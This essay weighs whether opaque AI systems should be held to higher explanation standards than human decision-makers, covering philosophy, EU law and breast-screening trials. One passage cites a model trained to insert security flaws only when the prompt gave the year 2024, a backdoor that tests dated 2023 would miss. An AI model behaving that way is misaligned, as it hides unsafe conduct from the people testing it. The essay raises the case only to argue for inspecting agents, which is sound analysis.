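An investigator can copy a lending model, change it and run it again, but can do none of this to a loan officer. Philosophers disagree about whether we should therefore hold the model to a higher standard. The widely cited paper *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott et al., 2019) argues that critics of opaque AI apply a standard that people could not meet either.

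### The double standard argument

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their reasoning in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as people who make decisions.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent.
3. So the worry is a mistake.

Zerilli and colleagues cite research in which people misreport their reasons as evidence that people are opaque, and they add examples from the courts. A judge who has already decided what outcome would be fair may search the precedents for support. Appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible, because the trial judge saw how the witness behaved. A review they cite found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly. Even when a sentencing judge states how much weight each factor received, nobody can see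 how the judge arrived at those weights.

To show that AI can do as well, they point to four kinds of explanation that programs can already produce. Their examples come from a 2018 study by Binns and colleagues about the price of car insurance. A program might tell a driver:

- which facts raised or lowered the predicted risk of an accident, such as trips at night
- how similar people fared (31% of drivers in their thirties got the cheapest price)
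- what happened to a past customer with a similar record
- what would have led to a different result, such as driving no more than 700 miles a month

The second step rests on the fact that patients and defendants already accept decisions by doctors and judges whose explanations are no better than these. Zerilli and colleagues therefore object to a 2018 report by a British House of Lords committee, which said AI should not be used for decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation". No judge could give such an explanation if it had to describe the process behind the decision, and the rule might exclude the most accurate systems from fields such as medicine.

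Hill's conclusion is stronger than that of Zerilli and colleagues, who support a legal right to an explanation and would like AI to be more transparent. They object only to holding a machine to a higher standard than a person who makes an equally important decision.

They also consider some reasons for treating people and machines differently. One is that a single algorithm can affect millions of people, but so can a supreme court, and they think the standard should depend on what is at stake rather than on who decides. Another is that nobody can dismiss or fine an algorithm. They reply that people need such threats only because their motives can lead them astray. This overlooks the motives of the company that sells the algorithm, which might prefer a profitable model to a fair one.

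Zerilli and colleagues accept that a stricter standard for AI would probably be right if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people. They add that, to their knowledge, nobody had argued that AI could also be more transparent. Kleinberg and colleagues argued something close to this that year, claiming that discrimination could be easier to detect in an algorithm than in a manager. If Kleinberg and colleagues are right, Zerilli and colleagues' reasoning allows a stricter standard for the algorithm, at least where the company has kept the necessary records.

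### Explanations in terms of beliefs and goals

Zerilli and colleagues want both people and machines to give explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. They take the idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways to explain what something does: describing its physics, describing how its parts work together, and treating it as an agent that acts on what it believes and wants. Dennett called the last the intentional stance.

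Suppose Mary stays at home on Saturday night and her friends want to know why. A description of her brain cells would be useless to them, even if someone could provide it. It would be much more helpful to tell them that she spent too much last week and is saving for a house. Zerilli and colleagues think the same is true of a lending model. A customer who asks why the bank refused her a loan can't use a list of the model's weights, but she can use the information that her debts counted heavily against her.

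They are right about what kind of explanation most people need. But such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful to the real reasons, as it would be if Mary had stayed at home to avoid someone. People often give false explanations of this kind, but that does not make such explanations good enough, especially if a machine's explanation could be checked and corrected.

### Unfamiliar processes

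Hill grants that people may be as opaque as AI but denies that we should therefore trust both equally. Two decision-makers could be equally opaque and still differ in how dangerous their hidden processes are. Hill argues that people's hidden processes are stable, safe and much the same from one person to the next, because they evolved slowly and in similar surroundings. AI systems change fast, learn from very different data and pursue whatever goals their developers give them.

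Hill's extreme example is the fear, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, that a powerful AI might carry out an instruction in a way that turned the universe into paper clips. No human manager would do that, so nobody has to examine a manager's thinking to rule it out. Discrimination is a more ordinary worry, because people will probably go on being prejudiced in familiar ways, but an AI system might treat a group unfairly in a way that nobody has seen before or thinks to look for. A plausible explanation would then make matters worse, because the decision would look normal.

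Some evidence suggests that AI is less familiar in this sense. People predicted other people's economic choices fairly well, but they wrongly expected GPT-4o to choose much as people do. The network that recognised pictures of horses by a watermark made a mistake no vet would make, and an inspector used to human mistakes might not have checked for it.

Hill's claim that people are uniform is less convincing for experts. Hill's example is ducking when someone swings a bat, which almost everyone does, but professional judgement varies more. The family doctors in Plymouth differed more in how they prescribed than in how they said they prescribed, and some Chilean loan officers discriminated against women while others did not. A familiar process can also do a lot of harm. Racial prejudice in hiring is an old problem, but researchers had to send 83,000 applications to identify some of the companies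 responsible.

A single model can even be more stable than a single person. If nobody changes its weights and it does not choose at random, it will treat the same loan file the same way next year, while a loan officer may not. Hill's point applies better to AI systems as a group. Developers replace their models often, and a bank that has spent months testing one model can't assume the next will make the same mistakes.

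The danger also depends on what a system can do. A model that can only approve or refuse loans may cause serious injustice, but it cannot do anything as strange as Hill's extreme example. An AI agent that can spend money and write its own programs has many more ways to do something unexpected. Hill's argument is mainly a reason to test the lending model for unfamiliar mistakes as well as familiar ones, but testing may not be enough for the agent. The model trained to insert security flaws only when the text gave the year as 2024 would have passed any test that gave the year as 2023, so there is a good case for looking inside an agent as well as testing it.

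### Faulty designs and reasons without words

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh describe two kinds of situation where explanations in terms of beliefs and goals are not enough, and where they would hold algorithms to a higher standard than people.

In one of these, a fault in the design has caused harm. Their example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, which killed 189 people. The aircraft had software that adjusted its angle in flight and relied heavily on a single sensor. When the sensor malfunctioned and sent the wrong angle, the software pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, an engineer needs to know that the design allowed one faulty sensor to have such an effect. Saying that the software "believed" the plane was climbing and "decided" to correct this describes what happened but does not help the engineer.

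Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that human behaviour, like an algorithm's, sometimes has to be explained by the mechanism behind it. For example, some people with a neurological disorder swear at others involuntarily, and it would be misleading to say they do it because they want to be insulting. But scientists can seldom trace a decision to the wiring of someone's brain, whereas developers usually know much more about how an algorithm is built, and they can also change it. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what our algorithms do than for what other people do, and should normally hold algorithms to a higher standard.

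This argument is convincing for conventional software, whose rules an engineer can read. It is less convincing for a neural network, because a developer may know everything about the design and still be unable to say why the network missed a tumour. Investigators can still ask what data the developers used, what they trained the network to predict, and how they tested it. Because the argument is about what investigators and engineers need, it is compatible with giving a customer the short explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend.

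Günther and Kasirzadeh's other kind of situation involves a system that works properly but whose reasons have no equivalent in ordinary language. They imagine a network that recognises pictures of dogs partly by calculating

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x is a number for the colour of one pixel. The network may be very accurate, but this quantity doesn't correspond to any belief about dogs. In Dennett's account, we may attribute a belief to a system only if doing so helps us predict what it will do. Saying that the network "believes" dogs have four legs would not help if it recognises a dog's head just as easily. Günther and Kasirzadeh call such a system a proper black box. They think we can explain it only by describing its design, since nobody could check whether a simpler explanation was faithful to it.

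Some human experts would be proper black boxes too. When radiologists sense cancer after half a second, they may be responding to a texture they have no words for and no beliefs about. A chick sexer who had never thought about the shape of the bump would be in the same position. The argument therefore shows that explanations in terms of beliefs fail for some judgements, whether a person or a machine makes them.

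Opacity is also less of a problem when people understand the information that goes into a decision. A bank can tell a customer that it would have approved the loan if the customer's debts had been £2,000 lower. The bank can check this by running the model again, without having to decide whether the model has beliefs about debt. For a model that classifies images, a similar statement about the colour of one pixel would be of no use to anyone, even if it were true.

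### Keeping to the reasons one has given

Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, argues that people's explanations affect their later decisions as well as describing past ones. Someone who gives a reason commits to acting in line with it, and others may criticise them if they do not. So even a reason that was false at first can become a good guide to what they do later.

Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she then hires someone with no experience, her colleagues will probably call her inconsistent. To avoid this, she may start to pay more attention to experience, even if she rejected the first applicant for another reason.

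Peters contrasts this with a program that predicts whether offenders will commit another crime, and a second program that explains the first one's predictions. Suppose the predictions depend on ethnicity, but the explanations cite age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanations will often seem to work, because people can correctly guess many of the predictions from age. But they will remain false until someone corrects them, because the second program doesn't influence the first. An official who gave the same false explanation would tend to rely more on age afterwards.

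Some of the evidence comes from later choice blindness experiments. People who had defended a face they originally rejected tended to pick that face when they saw the same pair again. Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a policy statement, then misled them about which side they had taken. Many did not notice and argued for the opposite position. Their attitudes still showed the change a week later, especially if they had given reasons.

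These experiments show that people tend to stick to a choice they have defended, but not that they stick to the reason they gave. Someone who praised a woman's earrings and later chose her again may still not care about earrings. A more direct test would ask doctors how much a family history of heart disease matters, then check whether they gave it that much weight in their next 100 cases. The Plymouth doctors had presumably been justifying their prescriptions for years, yet family history had no detectable effect on what most of them prescribed.

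Peters also argues that people would accuse each other of inconsistency much more often if stated reasons were usually a poor guide to behaviour. But this inconsistency is hard to notice from a few decisions, and revealing it in the doctors took 130 carefully constructed cases. The biased loan officers in Chile kept discriminating even after changing their beliefs about repayment. Peters does not claim that people always act on their stated reasons, and they probably do so most reliably when the reason is simple and others can easily see whether they follow it.

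An expert's intuitions may also have begun as good reasons. A doctor may have learned in medical school why a symptom matters, and after years of practice respond to it without remembering the explanation. This fits Anderson's account of how skills develop, but not the typists who apparently never memorised the keyboard. Peters thinks opacity is less worrying when it develops from good reasons than when a network has only found correlations in its data, but acknowledges that people can also absorb stereotypes until they apply them without thinking.

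Peters was writing about programs that explain a separate model, and said only that these programs could not "currently" influence that model. In a language model, the same network makes the decision and writes the explanation, and a reason it gives early in a conversation can affect its later answers. But if a bank starts a new conversation for each customer, the model will not have access to the reasons it gave the previous customer unless someone has saved them.

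Training can create a more lasting connection between a model's behaviour and its explanations. Guo and colleagues trained a model to explain its responses to hints, and when its behaviour later changed, its explanations changed to match in most cases. That weakens the claim that AI explanations are necessarily unconnected to the decisions they describe. However, Peters argues that in people the influence runs the other way, with their behaviour coming to match the explanations they give. To test whether this also happens in a model, researchers would have to get it to state a reason it had not used and then check whether it relied on that reason afterwards.

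Peters doubted that this would be worth building, because if a simple explanation controlled a complicated model, the explanation would contain all the rules needed to decide and the model would be redundant. This is true if the explanation covers the whole decision, but a bank could require its model to keep to one stated commitment, such as ignoring career breaks, and leave the rest of the decision to the model.

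### Why other people seem easier to understand

People may ask more of AI partly because they overestimate how well they understand each other. *The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, reports three experiments on this, each with about 400 online workers, some of them American. Each participant considered either a person or an algorithm judging whether a defendant would reoffend, assessing job applicants from video interviews, or diagnosing a disease from a scan.

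Half the participants immediately rated how well they understood how the decision was made, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The others had to explain it in detail before giving their rating. The table shows the average ratings.

| Decision-maker | Rated immediately | Rated after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm for the same job | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
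| Algorithm for the same job | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm for the same job | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who gave their rating immediately rated their understanding of the human 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than of the machine. Among those who first tried to explain the decision, the difference was only 0.2 to 0.8 points. Psychologists call this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth and had already found it for things like mechanical devices.

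Bonezzi and colleagues think we overestimate our understanding of human decisions more than algorithmic ones because we imagine how we would make the decision ourselves and assume that other people do the same. To test this, they told some of 400 new participants that ordinary people are good at judging whether a defendant will reoffend, and the rest that ordinary people are bad at it. Participants rated how well they understood how a judge or an algorithm makes this prediction, before and after trying to explain it. Among those told that ordinary people are good at the task, ratings fell by 1.38 points for the judge and 0.72 for the algorithm. Among the others, they fell by 0.48 and 0.91, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

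People's ratings of how well they understood their own judgement also correlated more strongly with their ratings of how well they understood the judge (0.76) than the algorithm (0.48). In a further experiment with 400 people, some wrote about how they differed from a radiologist or an algorithm before rating their understanding of it. This removed the extra overconfidence about the radiologist. Without the writing task, trying to explain the diagnosis lowered people's ratings by 1.06 points for the radiologist and 0.51 for the algorithm. With the task, ratings fell by 0.36 and 0.65.

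The experiments make a good case that people judge human decision-makers by imagining themselves in their place. It is less clear that the resulting sense of understanding is merely an illusion, because people may understand more about each other than they can put into words, just as experts do about their work. Someone who can't explain how a judge assesses a defendant might still predict the judge's decision better than they could predict an algorithm's. Bonezzi and colleagues did not ask for predictions, so participants might have lowered their ratings after failing to explain a decision only because their knowledge was tacit.

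The results could explain why people tolerate opacity in judges and doctors, but they don't show how we should respond. We could lower the standard for algorithms, as Zerilli and colleagues suggest, or raise it for people.

### Reasons from judges and officials

The law often requires judges and officials to give reasons, but it does not require them to describe the thought process that led to their decision. A judgment sets out the facts and how the relevant law applies to them. The losing side can use it to decide whether to appeal, and a higher court can use it to look for mistakes. If the reasons are sound, the judgment will usually stand, even if it began as a hunch.

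Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) argue in *All you need is…. justification* that algorithms, too, should help people understand why their decisions are correct. They argue that this would do more than transparency for fairness, trust and people's ability to challenge decisions.

However, a good justification can hide an unfair process. A bank might refuse a woman a loan because of her debts, which might be a good reason, even though it would have lent to a man who owed just as much. She could not discover the unequal treatment by asking whether the refusal was justified.

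### The right to an explanation from a machine

European law requires more than a justification when a machine makes the decision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, people are entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

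The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled on a case about an automated credit assessment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had found that she might not be able to pay. The agency told her that it had given certain facts about her equal weight. But the information it sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good, so it did not explain the refusal.

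The CJEU ruled that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation. The company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way the person can understand. A mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither would be short and clear. The company cannot refuse to explain by saying that its system is too complicated. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

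In effect, the court chose the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend, but required it to be faithful to how the decision was made. The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story about how a sensible lender might have decided. A company can also check a claim about what would have changed the result by running its model again. But such a claim can still leave out a great deal. Even if CK would have got the contract with a higher income, the model may also have penalised her for where she lived.

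Companies often say that explaining a model would reveal trade secrets. The court held that a company that says this must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access when it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

If a loan officer had refused CK without using any automated score, this right would not have applied. But a company cannot avoid it simply by having someone else act on the score. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the court decided that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, this applies when another company "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person.

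The EU AI Act's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024) extends the right to explanation to some decisions that people make with the help of AI. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk, including those used to assess creditworthiness. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person affected must consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

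A decision that a person makes with a model's help could be harder to explain faithfully than a fully automated one. A bank can test how its model produced a score, but the loan officer who saw the score may not know how much it influenced the decision. The officer might sincerely describe the score as a minor factor when it had determined the outcome.

It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU amended the Act, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the requirements for the listed high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Under the Act's amended *Entry into force and application*, the postponement covers three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so it seems to have applied since August 2026.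 But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a company might argue that nobody can rely on the right until those rules apply.

The GDPR right does not depend on these dates. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that they were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendment took effect.

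## When to rely on a decision nobody can explain

European law gives a refused customer the right to an explanation, but patients often take a doctor's advice without being able to follow the reasoning behind it. In *AI and the expert*, the philosopher Amber Ross (2022) argues that opaque AI should be compared with specialists such as doctors. Both sides in the debate about double standards instead compare AI with ordinary people, whom we expect to explain an important decision in a way most others can understand. We do not expect this of specialists, yet it is sensible to take their advice.

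Ross thinks people want AI to be transparent mainly so they can tell whether it is trustworthy. If so, there may be other ways to find out, as there are with doctors.

### What justifies deferring to an expert

The philosopher John Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that people can have good reason to believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to believe that someone else has the evidence. Hardwig believed in the theory of relativity, despite having struggled with first-year calculus and being unable to read the books that support the theory. On this account, it can be rational to believe an expert even if one:

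- has not done the research oneself
- could not do it, perhaps even with training
- cannot judge how good the expert's evidence is
- cannot understand the evidence or why it supports the expert's conclusion

These conditions describe how ignorant a person can be and still defer reasonably, but not whom to defer to, since a patient may be just as ignorant of a quack's methods. A person is justified in deferring when they have good reason to believe that the expert has studied the question in a sustained and systematic way. Hardwig thinks it can then be irrational to insist on thinking for oneself, because an untrained person's own conclusions would usually be worse.

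Ross adapts the conditions into three criteria for using an opaque model when the decision matters:

1. Neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale planned for the opaque model.
2. Transparent models cannot in practice do it.
3. Nobody can explain the opaque model in the time available.

The second criterion would exclude many lending models if a simple points system predicted repayment equally well. The third excludes a company that could explain its model but does not want to pay for the work. Ross accepts that many opaque models already in use may not meet these criteria.

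The first criterion seems too strict. It would rule out an opaque model that read mammograms better than radiologists do, because radiologists already read them for whole countries. Ross later asks, more usefully, whether a transparent process could do the task equally well in both accuracy and fairness. Ross also asks whether the benefits of success outweigh the harm from failure and the harm from not doing the task at all. Counting the second harm against the model appears to be the wrong way round, because serious harm from doing nothing is a reason to use the model.

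### Licences, colleagues and second opinions

Patients can rarely judge for themselves whether a doctor is competent, so they rely on medical schools and licensing boards. People with the relevant training run both, and the boards can take a licence away. Patients can also ask another doctor, although Hardwig points out that this only makes them depend on a different expert. When many independent experts agree, a layperson has further reason to believe them.

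Organisations that set technical standards have begun to do something similar for AI, but they have no long history to show that their approval means much. Ross suggests that we could measure a model's history in epochs instead of years. This is a poor substitute, because an epoch is one pass through the training examples, and the hundredth pass uses the same examples as the first. More passes would not have stopped the horse-recognising network from relying on the watermark.

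Ross's other suggestion is more promising. Developers could build several models with different designs and different training data, and see whether they agree. Suppose two models each give the wrong yes-or-no diagnosis in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 1% of cases and both are right in 81%, so when they agree, they are wrong only about 1.2% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, checking whether they agree doesn't help, because they are still wrong 10% of the time when they do. Models trained on overlapping data could be closer to the second case, as could doctors who learned from the same textbooks.

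The comparison between AI and specialists is weakest when it comes to checking the reasoning. When a cardiologist recommends surgery, another cardiologist can ask which findings mattered and may spot a bad inference. Hardwig thinks an expert's bias is more worrying for a layperson than for a colleague, because colleagues can test the expert's arguments. With an opaque model, there may be nobody who can do this. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes a definition of black boxes as algorithms that no person or group can survey.

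Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. A patient may trust a doctor who trusts the developer of an AI model, but the developer cannot say what in the patient's scan indicates cancer. The developer has only test results, which are evidence that the model is usually right.

Some human experts also have no colleagues who can check their reasoning. A second chick sexer can give a verdict on the same bird but cannot check how the first one reached theirs, and the same is probably true of radiologists who sense cancer in half a second. Hatcheries trusted sexers because their error rates were low, not because colleagues had questioned them. The lack of colleagues is therefore a good reason not to treat an opaque model like a cardiologist, whose reasoning other cardiologists can question. But one could still judge the model by its results, as hatcheries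 judged sexers.

### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex London argues that medicine has always relied on results in this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have long used lithium to steady patients' moods, though it is still uncertain how the drug works.

Doctors have sometimes relied on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A that were supposed to protect them. More of them developed cancer and more died than in the comparison group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

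London contrasts medicine with bridge building, where engineers understand the causes well enough for their explanations to be a good guide to what will stand up. Medical theories are much less complete, so London thinks careful testing is a better reason to trust a diagnosis than a plausible explanation. If an opaque model is more accurate than a simple one, choosing the simple one means some patients will go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests.

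The comparison with aspirin is not exact. A doctor who prescribes it may not know how it works but knows why this patient needs it. With an opaque diagnosis, the doctor lacks the reason for thinking that the patient is ill. London replies that doctors often cannot give this kind of reason either, for example when they judge from experience that a treatment will not suit someone with several other illnesses.

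One argument for interpretability in *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* is that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they cannot. This is a practical objection to London, since an accurate diagnosis does not help a patient if the doctor ignores it.

A neural network built to predict deaths from pneumonia shows why it matters what the tests measure. It predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the hospital records because doctors sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide who needed intensive care might have sent these patients home. The researchers therefore preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct.

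London concludes instead that regulators should approve a model only for the exact task it was tested on, much as they approve a drug for a particular illness. This rule would prevent the mistake if the test involved treating patients according to the model's advice. Checking the model against past records would not reveal the danger, because its predictions were right in those records.

### A trial of AI in breast screening

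Swedish researchers have tested an opaque model in the way London recommends. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two kinds of screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other kind, a neural network first scored each mammogram for risk. Two radiologists then read the high-risk ones and one read the rest, with the AI's help in spotting suspicious areas. The table includes detection rates from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

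| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared later, before any further screening, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with the AI found a larger share of cancers without increasing false alarms and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, although nobody could fully explain the AI's scores.

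The 80.5% is 6.4 divided by the sum of 6.4 and 1.55, so it can rise because screening finds more cancers or because fewer appear later. Here it rose mostly because screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women. Only 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared later, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is genuine, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The figures in the table do not show whether fewer women will die.

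The trial supports using an unexplained score to decide which mammograms deserve more attention. It does not show that AI could screen women alone, since a radiologist read every one. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of arguments on both sides, similarly finds a convincing case against letting black boxes act autonomously in medicine, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

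### Checking the answer instead of the machine

An unexplained answer is less worrying if someone can check it. When a model recommends that a woman come back for further examination, the examination will usually show whether she has cancer. If the model clears her, nobody may find out that it was wrong until she has symptoms. It is therefore safer to let an opaque model add women to the list for further examination than remove them from it.

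Mathematical proofs can be checked completely. In Lean, a computer language for writing proofs, every step must follow by fixed rules from definitions, axioms or earlier results. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and show that their sum is 2(m + n). As *Turing Agent* (2026) explains, a small trusted program called the kernel certifies the result. The check is the same whether the proof came from a mathematician or an opaque model, however often that model has been wrong before.

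Someone still has to check that the statement in Lean means what they think it means. If a careless definition of "even" included every whole number, the kernel would accept a proof that all whole numbers are even. But a person can usually check a statement much faster than a long proof.

Many mathematicians want a proof to give them understanding as well as certainty. In September 2026, Terence Tao published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but say that solving problems is only a means to understanding. In the past, anyone who solved a famous problem almost certainly had new ideas, which others could then study, simplify and teach. An AI system can produce a solution without anyone learning the ideas behind it.

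Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, adds that a proof can be too polished. When people write up a proof, they tend to reveal which parts they found hard, perhaps through an unusually careful step or an apologetic remark. Readers then know where to slow down, and Tao thinks this is one of the main ways mathematicians pass on tacit knowledge. A text that makes every step look equally easy may be pleasant to read but hard to learn from. Tao would treat a proof that no human can properly explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

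Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that ideas of mathematical understanding have always changed. Nguyen's example is the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages, too much for any one mathematician to absorb fully. It may likewise take many mathematicians to understand what an AI system has produced.

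Hardwig described a similar case in physics. An article on an experiment with short-lived particles had 99 authors, many of whom did not know how the others had arrived at particular numbers in it. Hardwig suggested that in such cases the community may know the result even though no individual does. But each part of that experiment, like each part of the classification, had someone who understood it, whereas an AI proof may have parts that nobody has ever understood. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) says it is unclear what it would mean for a community to know a result that none of its members has read.

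Whether someone needs to understand a proof depends on what they will use it for. An engineer who only needs to know that a formula is correct can rely on the kernel that checked the proof, but a mathematician who hopes to use the same method on another problem needs to understand the proof itself.

### When past accuracy stops being a guide

People cannot check most decisions the way they check a proof, so they have to rely on the model's past accuracy. That record is evidence of future accuracy only if conditions stay much the same. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms from 2015 and 2016. The system detected 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared over roughly the next three years, while the first human reader detected 43.7%.

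In 2023, the researchers ran the system at 12 sites in London without letting it affect anyone's care. The system gives each mammogram a score, and they had used the earlier images to set the cut-off for recalling a woman for further examination. At one of the two screening services involved, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women, compared with 3.8% for the first human reader. At the other, the figures were 12.3% and 5.3%. The system still ranked the mammograms about as well as before, but the cut-off no longer suited the new images. The researchers noticed the problem after about two weeks and raised the cut-off, which reduced the system's recall rates to 6.7% and 10%.

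Too many recalls are easy to notice. If the system had instead begun to recall too few women, the missed cancers might not have been found for years. Kelly and colleagues also found large variations from week to week, which make a gradual change hard to detect.

The model itself may also change, whereas aspirin is the same drug it was a century ago. The Swedish trial used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that this version gave the highest risk score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. The newer version may well be better, but the trial did not test it.

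A record is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a model makes a dangerous mistake with probability p each time, the chance that it makes none in n independent cases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A decision-maker who makes a dangerous mistake in 0.3% of cases has about a 5% chance of getting through 1,000 cases without one. So even after 1,000 faultless decisions, we cannot confidently rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 dangerous mistakes in a million decisions.

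These limits matter less for screening, where there are many similar cases, as long as researchers keep checking the results. They matter much more for decisions that are rare, unlike earlier decisions, or disastrous when wrong, such as whether to shut down a power grid during an attack. Experts' intuitions are unreliable there for a similar reason. Kahneman and Klein would trust intuition only where people have had consistent clues and plenty of feedback.

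### What a good record does not tell one person

A model can be right about most people and still be unfair to some groups. Kelly and colleagues compared the Google system with human readers across age groups, ethnic groups and levels of deprivation, and found no worrying differences. But their study included only 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity. If cancer was as common among them as in the whole study, about 20 had it, which is far too few to rule out a substantial difference.

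Results for a group also do not show whether an individual decision was fair. For this reason, the philosopher Scott Robbins, whom Ross quotes, opposes using opaque AI for decisions such as loans and criminal sentences, where some considerations are unacceptable however well they predict the outcome. Ross replies that unfairness is one harm among several, and that refusing to use a model can also harm vulnerable people.

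Ross's reply is stronger for some decisions than for others. A woman having a mammogram mainly wants any cancer to be found, and would probably not mind if a model used her age or ethnicity to find it. But a loan applicant can reasonably object to being refused because of their ethnicity, even if using ethnicity makes the bank's predictions more accurate. Accuracy is therefore not enough for decisions about loans, jobs and bail, and someone also has to test whether the model treats similar people alike.

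Even if a decision is fair, an applicant may need to know what to challenge. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its records wrongly list a debt that the applicant already repaid. Telling the applicant that the debt counted against them would help them find the mistake, but telling them that the model is right 95% of the time would not. In medicine, a reason can help the next doctor. The British screening service's software requires a reason for every recall, but the Google system did not provide one. A clinic told only that a mammogram looks suspicious does not know where to look.

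A woman who is recalled will have another examination, which may show that the recall was unnecessary. But if a court keeps a defendant in custody because a model predicts that they would not return for trial, nobody will find out whether they would have returned. A wrong prediction will not appear as a mistake in the model's record, so the defendant has to be able to challenge it when the court makes its decision.
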